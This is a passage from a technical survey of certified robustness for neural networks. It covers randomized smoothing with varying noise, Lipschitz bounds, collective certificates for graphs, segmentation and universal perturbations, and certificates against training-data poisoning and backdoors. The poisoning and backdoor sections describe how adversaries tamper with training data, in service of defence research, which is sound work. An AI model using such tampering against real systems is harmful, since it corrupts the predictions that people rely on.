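The reason is that Gaussian noise in many dimensions has almost constant length. With $N$ pixel values, the length is close to $\sigma\sqrt N$ and typically varies by only about $0.7\sigma$. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\sigma=0.5$, nearly all noisy copies lie in a thin shell about 27.7 from the original. If a neighbouring input uses noise that is 5% weaker, its copies lie about 26.3 away. The gap of 1.4 is about four times the typical variation in length, so the shells hardly overlap, even if the two inputs are practically identical. A base classifier could label the copies in one shell "cat"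 and those in the other "dog", and the vote at the first input would not reveal the change.

Súkeník and colleagues derive a limit from this. Let $p$ be the estimated probability of the winning label at $x_0$, and let $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ be the noise levels at $x_0$ and at its neighbour $x_1$, with $\sigma_1$ the smaller. The vote at $x_0$ cannot certify the answer at $x_1$ if

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}+1-\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2}\ <\ \frac{2\ln(1-p)}{N}.$$

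The largest reductions in noise that this condition leaves open are:

| Dataset | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ | $p=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.4% | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

With constant noise of 0.5 and $p=0.999$, a CIFAR-10 image gets a certified radius of 1.55. If the noise varies, certifying even a radius of 1 requires every input within that distance to use noise of at least about 0.477. Meeting this condition is not sufficient, because the table covers two inputs at essentially the same place, and certifying a more distant input requires noise levels that are even closer together.

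They also give a valid certificate for noise that varies slowly enough. It requires a number $r$ such that

$$\big|\ln\sigma(x_0)-\ln\sigma(x_1)\big|\ \le\ r\,\|x_0-x_1\|_2$$

for all pairs of inputs. At each distance, the certificate then assumes the most harmful noise levels that this condition allows. In the experiments $r$ was 0.01 or 0.02. With $r=0.01$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise cannot even double between an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image. These are about 55 apart, and over that distance $\sigma$ can grow by a factor of at most 1.74.

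Their program used stronger noise for images far from their 20 nearest training images, on the theory that isolated images also tend to be far from a decision boundary. This improved certified accuracy over constant noise at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by allowing some certified radii above the usual maximum, but generally reduced it at 0.5. Changes in ordinary accuracy were not statistically significant, and numerical problems prevented the researchers from using the method on ImageNet.

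### Certifying the choice of noise

In 2025, Sun and colleagues found a way to vary the noise much more without keeping a memory. Their system chooses from a short list of noise levels and certifies that the choice stays the same throughout a neighbourhood. Suppose the system chooses $\sigma_0$ everywhere within $R_\sigma$ of $x_0$, and the ordinary certificate for $g_{\sigma_0}$ has radius $R_c$. For any $x$ closer than both radii,

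$$h(x)=g_{\sigma_0}(x)=g_{\sigma_0}(x_0)=h(x_0).$$

The first equality holds because the noise level is the same at $x$, and the ordinary certificate guarantees the second. So the deployed system is stable within $\min(R_\sigma,R_c)$.

To certify the choice of noise level, they treat it as another classification problem, in which a second network predicts a noise level for each image. They apply randomized smoothing to this network with one fixed noise level for all images, which makes it stable and gives $R_\sigma$. They then smooth the ordinary classifier with the chosen level and compute $R_c$. Each step is allowed an error probability of $\alpha/2$, so by the union bound the combined certificate is false with probability at most $\alpha$.

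In the cat-and-dog example, the choice of noise must change somewhere between 0 and 1. If it changes at 0.8, the certified radius at 0 can be at most 0.8, instead of the invalid 1.66. The answers no longer depend on the order of the inputs.

This is consistent with the limits Súkeník and colleagues identified. Noise levels may differ greatly between distant images, but wherever the level jumps, the certified regions around images on either side end before the jump. An image close to a jump therefore gets a small certified radius, no matter how clear the vote on its label is.

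Sun and colleagues report that their method raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier input-dependent methods, at budgets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These gains are relative, so an increase from 40% to 48% would count as 20%. Classifying an image took about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing. On ImageNet, the method improved results by 8.6% to 17.1% at budgets between 0.5 and 1.5.

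Their guarantee still covers one input at a time. To claim that 10,000 certificates are all true, the system has to divide $\alpha$ among 20,000 steps, two for each input. With 100,000 noisy copies, the extra step lowers the largest possible radius only from $3.60\sigma$ to $3.59\sigma$.

In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) also vary the noise from pixel to pixel. The certified region is then an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise, and the size of the largest ball inside it depends on the pixel with the least noise. Their theorem assumes the same pattern of noise at the original image and at every perturbed version. A program that generates a new pattern for each image it receives can break this assumption, so the problem of the two inputs returns. If the pattern is fixed throughout one certification,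 the certificate holds for the classifier with that pattern, but a system that receives only the perturbed image cannot determine which pattern was used for the original.

### One bound for every input

A Lipschitz-bounded network avoids both problems because a single constant limits how steeply its scores can change anywhere. Brau and colleagues describe how to build one. The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. ReLU units have a constant of 1. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network.

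Multiplying the layer constants of an ordinary trained network also gives a valid bound, but usually one too loose to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a product of about 58. With that bound, a margin of 10 between the top two scores certifies a Euclidean radius of only 0.12, even if the network's true constant is much smaller. Engineers therefore build the limit into each layer and train the network to produce large margins under it.

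Once the network's Lipschitz constant is known, the margin at any input gives a certificate after a single run of the network, instead of the 100,000 runs used in smoothing. All the certificates describe the same network. None has a probability of error that would need to be divided among the inputs, so if the constant is correct, all the certificates are true together, even for ten million inputs. However, the network has to fit the data without steep changes in its scores, whereas smoothing works with any base classifier.

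Smoothing with fixed noise has a similar bound. Cohen and colleagues note that applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to a label's probability under noise gives a function that changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. This constant is the same at every input, and only the estimates of the label probabilities are uncertain. Tuning $\sigma$ to each input gives up the shared constant, which is why certificates at different inputs can then conflict.

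When certificates share a bound, a wrong Lipschitz constant or a bug in the program that uses it can also invalidate them across an entire dataset, as happened with the faulty certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray examined. By contrast, the random errors of smoothing affect at most about one input in a thousand at the usual setting.

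## Many predictions from one shared input

Counting certificates can understate robustness when the predictions come from a single input, even if the certificates all hold at once. For example, a segmentation network labels every pixel of a photograph, and a node classifier labels every document in a citation network. An adversary who wants to change many of these labels must do so with one altered photograph or graph.

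Write $f_n(x)$ for the $n$-th prediction on input $x$, and $y_n$ for its value before the attack. Then

$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_n \mathbf 1\big[f_n(x')=y_n\big]\ \ \ge\ \ \sum_n\ \min_{x'}\ \mathbf 1\big[f_n(x')=y_n\big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over all inputs within the budget. On the left, the adversary chooses one altered input for all predictions. On the right, it may choose a different one for each prediction, which is what we assume when we certify predictions separately and count them. The separate count is therefore a valid lower bound. For a test set of separate photographs, as we saw at the start, the two sides are equal.

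### Ten nodes and one edit

Suppose a graph has ten nodes in five pairs. Each pair has one critical edge, and deleting it changes the labels of both nodes in the pair but no others. The adversary may delete one edge.

Every node has an edge whose deletion changes its label, so the separate count guarantees none of the ten labels. But eight labels stay the same whichever edge the adversary deletes, so the collective count guarantees eight. It guarantees six with two deletions and doesn't fall to zero until there are five.

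How much the two counts differ depends on how many predictions each edit affects. If a single deletion changed all ten labels, both counts would be zero. Attacks can also conflict. For example, one label may change only if the adversary inserts a certain edge, and another only if the adversary leaves that edge out.

### Combining single-node certificates

In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023; first appeared in 2021) describe the first certificate that accounts for the shared input. They tested it on networks such as Citeseer, which has 2,110 documents, 3,668 links and six classes. Each document has attributes with values of 0 or 1, such as whether it contains a certain word.

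A graph neural network labels a node by repeatedly combining its attributes with those of its neighbours. In a two-layer network, information travels at most two steps along the edges, so changes farther away cannot affect the node's label. The part of the graph that can affect a label is called its receptive field.

The method can start from any certificate for single nodes. Suppose the adversary may only add attributes, by changing a 0 to a 1. For each node $n$, let $p_n$ be the smallest number of additions for which the certificate no longer guarantees the node's label.

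Only additions inside the receptive field count towards $p_n$. If an adversary makes 100 additions and just three are in node $n$'s receptive field, we can undo the other 97 without affecting the node's label. That leaves three additions, so the certificate guarantees the label whenever $p_n$ is greater than three.

An optimisation program then looks for the most damaging way to spend the budget. Let $b_m$ be the number of additions at node $m$, and let $\psi^{(n)}_m$ be 1 if node $m$ is in the receptive field of node $n$ and 0 otherwise. The variable $t_n$ is 1 if node $n$ loses its guarantee. For $N$ nodes and a total budget of $r$ additions, the program solves

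$$\min_{b,\,t}\ \Big(N-\sum_n t_n\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_m \psi^{(n)}_m b_m\ \ge\ p_n t_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le r .$$

The first constraint allows $t_n=1$ only if the field of node $n$ contains at least $p_n$ additions. The minimum is the number of labels certain to stay the same. In a version of the ten-node example with attribute additions, each pair of nodes has its own receptive field, every $p_n$ is 1, and $r$ is 1. The program can set $t_n=1$ for only one pair, so the minimum is eight.

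Because $b_m$ and $t_n$ must be whole numbers, exact solutions take too long on large graphs. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow fractions, which turns the problem into a linear program that is quick to solve. This gives the adversary extra options, such as breaking half a node, so the minimum can fall but not rise, and the guarantee remains valid. If every $p_n$ in the example were 2, a single addition could break nothing and the exact answer would be ten. The relaxed program would put one addition in a pair's field, set $t_n=\tfrac12$ for both nodes and return nine.

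The full version also covers attribute deletions and changes to edges. It replaces the single number $p_n$ with a list of minimal combinations, such as "three attribute deletions" or "one attribute deletion and one edge deletion". A node loses its guarantee when the changes in its field reach any combination on the list. The program can also limit the changes at each node, or the number of nodes the adversary controls, even if the single-node certificates cannot.

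If the single-node certificates come from randomized smoothing, the unrelaxed program gives the best guarantee possible from the smoothed predictions and their receptive fields alone. The program does not account for conflicts between attacks, because it counts the changes in each receptive field without recording what they do. It also helps little if the adversary can add edges. A new edge can connect any two nodes, so each node's receptive field must include every node that the adversary could bring within two steps of it.

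### What the increase from 7 to 351 measures

Schuchardt and colleagues trained two-layer networks on Citeseer, smoothed them and certified every node they had not used for training or validation. For attribute deletions, the "average certifiable radius" rose from 7.18 with the separate count to 351.73 with the collective certificate. They define this average as

$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_{r\ge0} r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_{r\ge0}\omega(r)},$$

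where $\omega(r)$ is the share of nodes with guaranteed labels when the adversary may make $r$ deletions anywhere in the graph.

The formula averages the budgets, weighting each by the share of nodes certified at that budget, so it does not measure how many deletions a typical node survives. A certificate that covered all nodes up to a budget of 700 and none beyond it would average 350, but so would one that covered only 1% of the nodes up to 700. The increase from 7 to 351 shows that the collective guarantees extend to much larger budgets, but not how many nodes they cover at those budgets.

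On Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 nodes, the separate count could guarantee that half of the labels would stay the same after up to 6 attribute deletions, while the collective certificate could guarantee this for up to 39.

The improvement also occurs without smoothing. With a deterministic single-node certificate and a limit of 21 attribute additions per node, the average on Citeseer rose from 17.12 to 971.36. Graph structure also affects the result. Among Cora-ML, Citeseer and the larger PubMed, the separate count certified the highest share of nodes on Cora-ML, while the collective certificate certified the highest share on PubMed. In the attribute-deletion experiments, the linear program took 0.29 seconds on Citeseer and about five and a half minutes on PubMed.

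### Different noise for different parts of an image

Most segmentation networks have no small receptive fields to exploit, so any pixel may influence any label, although nearby pixels usually matter most. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) extends the method to such networks.

Combining standard smoothing certificates gives the same count as treating each prediction separately, because each certificate guarantees a label only within a ball around the whole image. If the adversary moves the image by a distance $\varepsilon$ in any direction, every certificate with a radius of $\varepsilon$ or less fails at the same time. Improving on this count requires certificates that show which parts of the image affect each label.

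Localized smoothing obtains this information by using a different pattern of noise for each part of the output. The program divides the image into a grid. To label the pixels in one cell, it adds weak noise to that cell and stronger noise to cells farther away, and then takes a vote over many noisy copies. If the noise on input value $d$ has standard deviation $s_d$ and the winning label has probability $q$, the label is safe as long as

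$$\sum_d \frac{(x'_d-x_d)^2}{s_d^2}\ <\ \big(\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)^2 .$$

Changes to distant cells count for less because $s_d$ is larger there. A linear program like the one for graphs then divides the adversary's total squared distance among the cells.

Suppose an image has two halves, the noise for each label is 0.2 in the label's own half and 1.0 in the other, and $\Phi^{-1}(q)=2$ for every label. The adversary can break the certificates in the left half by moving that half a distance of 0.4, because $0.4^2/0.2^2=4$. The same holds for the right half. Breaking the certificates in both halves takes a total distance of at least 0.55. For budgets between 0.4 and 0.55, counting each label's certificate separately guarantees no labels, but the collective certificate guarantees the labels in one half of the image.

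A test of the method used 100 photographs from Pascal-VOC, a standard segmentation dataset, with a U-Net network and a three-by-five grid. In one setting, separate counting certified nothing beyond a Euclidean budget of 0.45, while the linear program gave guarantees up to 1.15.

They also compared the method with SegCertify, which adds the same noise everywhere, certifies each pixel separately and corrects for the number of pixels. To measure accuracy, they used mean intersection over union: for each class, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area the two cover together, averaged over classes. With one choice of noise levels, localized smoothing scored 6.1 points higher on this measure than SegCertify did at a similar setting, and its average certified radius was slightly larger, at 0.25 against 0.24. (In this paper the average radius is the area under the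 curve of certified accuracy against the budget.)

This comparison favoured localized smoothing because both methods used 10,240 noisy copies per pixel, but localized smoothing needs a separate set for each of its 15 cells, or 153,600 copies in total. When SegCertify also had 153,600 copies, it did better at most settings, and localized smoothing kept an advantage only among some of the more accurate models. On Citeseer, where a label depends mainly on nearby nodes, localized smoothing balanced accuracy and robustness better than ordinary smoothing with the same total number of samples.

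### Certifying a million pixels at once

Lipschitz-bounded networks offer a much faster way to combine pixel certificates. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (December 2025), Massena, Friedrich and colleagues built such a network from DeepLabV3, a common segmentation design.

Their method treats the scores for all pixels as one long list. If the image moves by a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, the whole list moves by at most $L\varepsilon$. Changing the label of pixel $i$ requires its own scores to move by at least $LR_i$, where $R_i$ is the pixel's certified radius, or zero if its label is already wrong. Scores for different pixels occupy different places in the list, so their squared movements add up. If $B$ is the set of pixels with wrong labels after the attack, then

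$$\sum_{i\in B}R_i^2\ \le\ \varepsilon^2 .$$

To find the largest possible $B$, a program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, until the budget runs out. This is the same procedure as the attack on a whole dataset that starts with the points that require the least budget. Here, though, it gives only an upper limit on the damage, because an adversary may be unable to move the scores in the most harmful direction.

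If every pixel in an image has a certified radius of 0.01, a perturbation within a budget of 0.1 can change at most 100 labels, since $100\times0.01^2=0.1^2$. For an image with a million pixels, the collective bound therefore guarantees 99.99% of the labels, while counting each pixel separately guarantees none. The collective bound holds because $L$ limits the total movement of all the scores. It does not require the network to have receptive fields, but it would not follow from the individual radii alone.

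Conversely, to make at least $k$ pixels wrong, the adversary needs a distance of at least the square root of the sum of the $k$ smallest values of $R_i^2$.

Massena and colleagues compared the method with SegCertify on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, using images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels:

| Budget ($L_2$) | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Network runs per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
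| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.8% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 53.5% | 60 | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.1% | 80 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.3% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 38.9% | 60 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.8% | 120 | 63.3 s |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster, but smoothing gives higher certified accuracy if it has enough time. The two methods used different networks. Because smoothing is so slow, the researchers tested SegCertify on only 100 images.

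The budgets are very small for images of this size. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a Euclidean budget of 0.1 lets an adversary change either a single colour value by about 25 levels out of 255, or every value in the image by about 0.014 levels.

The paper also certifies a network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel, where a missed polyp could harm the patient. The certificate guarantees that the network misses on average at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels at a budget of 0.1, and at most 87.1% at 0.3. These guarantees are probably too weak for medical use, although the true worst case may be better.

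Images also differ considerably in how much they can withstand. The average budget needed to make the network miss 70% of the polyp pixels is at least 0.423, but at a budget of 0.3 the certified upper limit on the miss rate averages 87.1%. If these figures average over the same images, the limit must be at least 70% for more than half of them, so the certificate at 0.3 cannot rule out a 70% miss rate on those images.

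### One perturbation for every image

A single attack can also work on many separate images. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal adversarial perturbations, each a single pattern that makes a network misclassify most images it is added to. The adversary computes the pattern once and doesn't need to see each new image before attacking it. A faulty camera that distorts every picture in the same way has a similar effect.

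For $n$ images with correct labels $y_i$, the lowest accuracy that a shared perturbation $\delta$ can cause is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big],$$

which is at least the robust accuracy on the same images. It can be much higher, because the perturbations that defeat different images may be incompatible.

The earlier classifier with a cut-off at 0.5 correctly labels the input 0.4 "low" and the input 0.6 "high". With a budget of 0.2, an adversary can get either input mislabeled by moving 0.4 up past the cut-off or 0.6 down past it. But a shared perturbation moves both inputs in the same direction, so one that pushes 0.4 over the cut-off also pushes 0.6 farther above it. Robust accuracy is therefore 0%, while the lowest accuracy under a shared perturbation is 50%.

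Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, present what they describe as the first certificate for this kind of attack on an ordinary trained network. A verifier computes a straight-line lower bound on the margin of each image against each wrong label:

$$\text{margin}_{ij}(\delta)\ \ge\ a_{ij}\cdot\delta+b_{ij}\qquad\text{for all }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

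Separate certification finds the worst $\delta$ for each of these bounds. Zeng and colleagues instead look for the single $\delta$ that leaves the fewest images with positive bounds against every wrong label. This is again a mixed-integer program, whose size depends on the number of images and classes but not on network size. In the example, the margins are $0.1-\delta$ and $0.1+\delta$. Each can fall to $-0.1$, but they always add up to 0.2, so at least one is positive for any $\delta$.

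They certified 100 random images at a time and averaged the results over three runs:

| Network | Budget ($L_\infty$) | Certified separately | Certified for a shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 6/255 | 69.0% | 78.7% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 1/255 | 51.0% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

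The first two rows use one network design, and the last two use another. A zero means the verifier's bounds are too loose at that budget to rule out a shared perturbation that defeats every image, but such a perturbation may not exist.

A certificate for a random batch of images also gives a lower bound on accuracy over the population, after a correction for sampling error. Some fixed perturbation $\delta^*$ lowers population accuracy the most. The certificate covers every perturbation, including $\delta^*$, so the accuracy it guarantees is at most the batch's accuracy under $\delta^*$. On a large random batch, that accuracy is close to the population's accuracy under $\delta^*$, so the only correction needed is the sampling error for this single perturbation. For 1,000 images and 90% confidence, the correction is about 3.5 percentage points. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network and a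 budget of 6/255, this gave a guaranteed accuracy of 84.73% on new images under any one shared perturbation.

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, tighten the bounds themselves. A verifier has some freedom in choosing the straight lines, and Zeng and colleagues choose them for each image separately. Banerjee and Singh's program, RACoon, chooses them jointly for small groups of images, to prove that no perturbation defeats the whole group. It gives the images weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 and checks whether the weighted average of their bounds stays positive:

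$$\sum_i\lambda_i b_i\ -\ \varepsilon\,\Big\|\sum_i\lambda_i a_i\Big\|_1\ >\ 0 .$$

If it does, then under every perturbation within the budget, at least one image in the group is still classified correctly. In the example with 0.4 and 0.6, the slopes are $-1$ and $+1$. With equal weights the slopes cancel and leave 0.1, so no shared perturbation can cause both images to be misclassified.

RACoon improved on the certified accuracy of Zeng and colleagues' method by up to 16.5 percentage points on MNIST and 22 points on CIFAR-10. In another test, networks read strings of 20 binary digits under a shared distortion, and RACoon lowered the certified maximum number of misread digits by up to eight. However, the batches contained only 20 MNIST images or 10 CIFAR-10 images, and the program does not scale to networks for ImageNet. With one batch of 20 images, the correction for sampling error would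 be about 24 points at 90% confidence. The experiments used ten batches, and averaging over ten independent batches reduces the correction to under 8 points.

Developers can also train a network against shared perturbations. Ordinary robust training minimises the average of each image's worst loss. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, aim instead to minimise the worst average loss that one shared perturbation can cause. This is hard to compute, so their method, CITRUS, trains the network on each image with perturbations computed for the other images in the batch. It leaves out the image's own worst perturbation, because a perturbation that fools only one image adds little to the average loss.

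CITRUS raised accuracy on unaltered images by up to 10.3% over earlier certified training methods. It also reached 35.62% certified accuracy against shared perturbations, compared with 1.51% for networks trained on universal attacks without certificates. These guarantees are useful only if the adversary must use the same perturbation on every image.

An adversary who alters the training data faces a similar constraint, because one altered training set has to damage all the predictions. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) give collective certificates for that case.

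## Training data that has been tampered with

An adversary who alters the training data changes the classifier rather than the test input. This is a practical concern because developers often collect training data from the web or from users. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* cites Carlini and colleagues, who showed that $60 would have been enough to poison several widely used web-scale datasets.

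### A certificate for one answer

Let $S$ be the training set, $A$ the learning algorithm and $A_S$ the classifier it produces. A poisoning certificate of size $r$ at a test input $x$ guarantees that

$$A_{S'}(x)=A_S(x)\quad\text{for every training set } S' \text{ with } d(S,S')\le r .$$

This is the definition of point stability with the training set in place of the input. The distance $d$ counts changed labels if the adversary can only change labels, and otherwise counts inserted plus deleted examples.

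Developers may have to compute the certificate from data that an adversary has already altered. The certificate is still useful because the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions. If the certificate covers up to $r$ changes and the adversary made at most $r$, the clean training set is within $r$ changes of the altered one, so a classifier trained on the clean data would have given the same answer.

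*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* contrasts certificates for individual predictions with earlier defences, which limited the error over the whole test distribution. Suppose a bank has proof that 100 altered training examples can lower its model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. This doesn't protect any particular loan applicant, because an adversary could still turn 100 right answers out of 10,000 into wrong ones, including the answer for an applicant it chose.

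A poisoning certificate protects the person whose answer it covers only against tampering that would change that answer. Rosenfeld (2020) points out in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that a wrong answer with a certificate would also have been wrong without the tampering. When the labels are known, the share of answers that are both correct and certified is again a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

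To obtain certificates, Rosenfeld's group applied randomized smoothing to the training labels. In principle, one trains many classifiers, each time flipping every label with probability $q$, and takes a vote. If there are two classes and a share $p$ of the classifiers gives the winning answer, that answer is safe against $r$ flipped labels as long as

$$r\ \le\ \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}} .$$

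With $p=0.99$, this allows 4 flips at $q=0.3$ and 19 at $q=0.4$. But noisier labels produce worse classifiers, so $p$ tends to fall as $q$ rises.

Training thousands of networks for each certificate would be impractical, so the group used fixed features from an existing network and fitted only a linear classifier to the labels by least squares. Each prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels, and a formula gives a lower bound on $p$ without sampling. The certificates therefore have no probability of error, unlike those from ordinary smoothing.

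When an adversary flipped 4% of the training labels, an undefended network did worse than guessing at telling handwritten 1s from 7s, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 75%. Without an attack, the smoothed classifier was 94.5% accurate and the undefended network was 99.1% accurate.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A simpler defence also covers inserted and deleted examples. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into separate parts, train one classifier on each, and return the majority answer. They assign each example to a part using a hash function, which computes a number from the example's content, so an inserted example changes only its own part. If the first thousand examples went to part 1 instead, the next thousand to part 2 and so on, one insertion near the beginning could push an example into every later part.

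Suppose five classifiers vote on a loan, four for "approve" and one for "reject". An adversary who corrupts one part controls one vote and can at worst make the result 3–2, so the answer is still "approve". By corrupting two parts, it can make the result 2–3. In general, each corrupted part can reduce the winner's lead by two votes. The answer is therefore safe against $r$ corrupted parts if the lead is greater than $2r$. (A lead of exactly $2r$ may end in a tie, and *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a rule that gives ties to the class that comes first in a fixed order.)

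Inserting or deleting an example affects one part. Modifying an example can affect two, because its new content may move it to a different part. The 4–1 vote is therefore safe against one insertion but not necessarily against one modification.

The certificate requires no knowledge of the networks, since it assumes that the adversary can control the vote of any classifier whose part of the data it alters. However, each classifier learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 inserted images, but on CIFAR-10 they certified at least half against only nine. To withstand 500 insertions, the winning class needs a lead of at least 1,000 votes. This requires at least 1,000 parts, which contain 60 digits or fewer on average. A network can learn to read digits from so few examples, but 60 photographs are too few to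 learn the ten classes of CIFAR-10 well.

Levine and Feizi have another version for adversaries who can change only labels, in which each classifier learns from all the training images but uses the labels of only one part. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several classifiers, in a fixed pattern that yields stronger certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that both this method and plain partition voting come within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture is true and the classifiers need as few examples as possible to learn.

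Voting also helps against backdoors, where the adversary trains the classifier to respond to a pattern and later adds that pattern to a test input. A certificate for the input with the pattern guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer as it would have if trained on clean data. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, this defense assumes that the pattern would not fool a classifier trained on clean data.

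### One corrupted part, several predictions

The adversary must choose one altered training set for all test inputs, so counting certificates separately can again be too pessimistic. Suppose five parts vote 3–2 on each of three test points, with two possible labels. Parts 1, 2 and 3 support the majority on point A, parts 3, 4 and 5 on point B, and parts 1, 2 and 4 on point C. Corrupting any one of a point's three supporters can flip its label, so the separate count guarantees none of the three predictions. But no part supports all three majorities:

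| Corrupted part | Predictions it can flip | Predictions certain to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C | B |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | A and B | C |
| 4 | B and C | A |
| 5 | B | A and C |

If the adversary corrupts any one part, at least one prediction stays the same, although nobody can know in advance which one. If it corrupts parts 1 and 3, it can flip all three predictions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compute this joint count with an integer program like those used for graphs and images. The program searches for the set of corrupted parts that changes the most predictions. The result is exact if the adversary controls every vote of a corrupted part, but the problem is NP-hard. For larger problems, they divide the test points into batches, find the worst attack on each batch and add up the changed predictions. The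 adversary can then use a different attack on each batch, so the guarantee is still valid but may be too low. With one point per batch, this method gives the separate count.

They tested 10,000 predictions on each of four datasets. Bank and Electricity consist of tables of records, which they split into 20 parts. The other two consist of images, which they split into 50. The table shows how many predictions were certain to stay the same, whether right or wrong, when the adversary could corrupt 10% or 20% of the parts:

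| Dataset | 10%, separate count | 10%, joint count | 20%, separate count | 20%, joint count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9,009 | 9,209 | 5,778 | 5,968 |
| Electricity | 9,738 | 9,821 | 9,461 | 9,608 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9,307 | 9,472 | 8,671 | 8,887 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7,268 | 7,854 | 5,320 | 5,912 |

The improvements are small compared with those for graph classifiers under attack at test time. An edit to a graph affects only nearby labels, whereas every part of a training set affects the vote on every test point, so attacks on different predictions conflict less. The improvements also tend to shrink as the adversary's budget grows. On Bank, the joint count reduced the number of predictions at risk by 29.7% when the adversary could corrupt one part, but by only 4.6% when it could corrupt five. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger budget allows many more combinations of parts, so at least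 one combination is likely to break most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

Joint counting cannot make up for a poor division of the data. Ordinary bagging trains each classifier on a random subset that may overlap with others. With 20 subsets that each hold 5% of the data, an example belongs to one subset on average, but about ten of the 35,211 examples in Bank belong to six by chance. Two such examples could affect a majority of the votes. With ordinary bagging on Bank, both counts fell to zero at the 10% budget. Chen and colleagues therefore assign examples by hash functions, which limit how many subsets each example can enter. When the subsets do not overlap, as in the table, this method is the same as Levine and Feizi's partition voting.

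### Exact counts for graph classifiers

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* found a much larger difference between separate and joint counts. Instead of using a vote, it certifies ordinary graph networks by modelling how the training labels affect the trained network.

The adversary's problem is normally nested, because the adversary chooses the labels and training then sets the weights. For an infinitely wide network with a suitable loss, however, training gives the same result as a support vector machine, a simpler classifier whose solution satisfies known equations and inequalities. The paper adds these as constraints to the adversary's problem, which turns it into a single mixed-integer program. No step is approximate, so both the separate and the joint counts are exact for infinitely wide networks.

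The test graph Cora-MLb contains the two largest classes of the citation network Cora-ML, and the networks learned from 20 labelled documents. With a budget of 20%, or four labels, none of the graph networks had any guaranteed predictions under the separate count. Under the joint count, every network in the comparison had more than 40% of its predictions guaranteed. So for each document, changing some set of four labels would change the graph networks' prediction, but no single set would change as many as 60% of the tested predictions. Both counts are exact, so the difference is not due to loose certificates.

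The choice of count can also affect which network looks best. With two changed labels on Cora-MLb, APPNP had the highest separate count, but SGC had the highest joint count.

The damage also levelled off in the joint count. The guaranteed share for SGC fell by 25.6 points between one and two changed labels, but by only 0.8 between four and five. The paper does not determine the cause. Having only two classes may be a factor. An attack that makes a network give every document the same label does not change the predictions that already had that label.

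For networks of finite width, the certificates hold only with high probability and only if the network is wide enough. Solving the joint program also takes a lot of computation, so on the real graphs it covered only random samples of 50 documents. The method can handle graphs up to about the size of Cora-ML.

### How many labels would flip one answer

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an adversary who knows that the victim will train a linear classifier but not how. They defined the robustness of a test point as the smallest number of training labels the adversary must change so that some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the label the adversary wants. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

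They therefore compute lower and upper limits on it. For the lower limit, they split the training set into parts, solve the problem exactly on each part and add up the results. This is valid because the best solution for the whole set also solves the problem on each part, though it may not be the best solution for that part. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the test point with the desired label, train a classifier and count how many of the original training labels it gets wrong.

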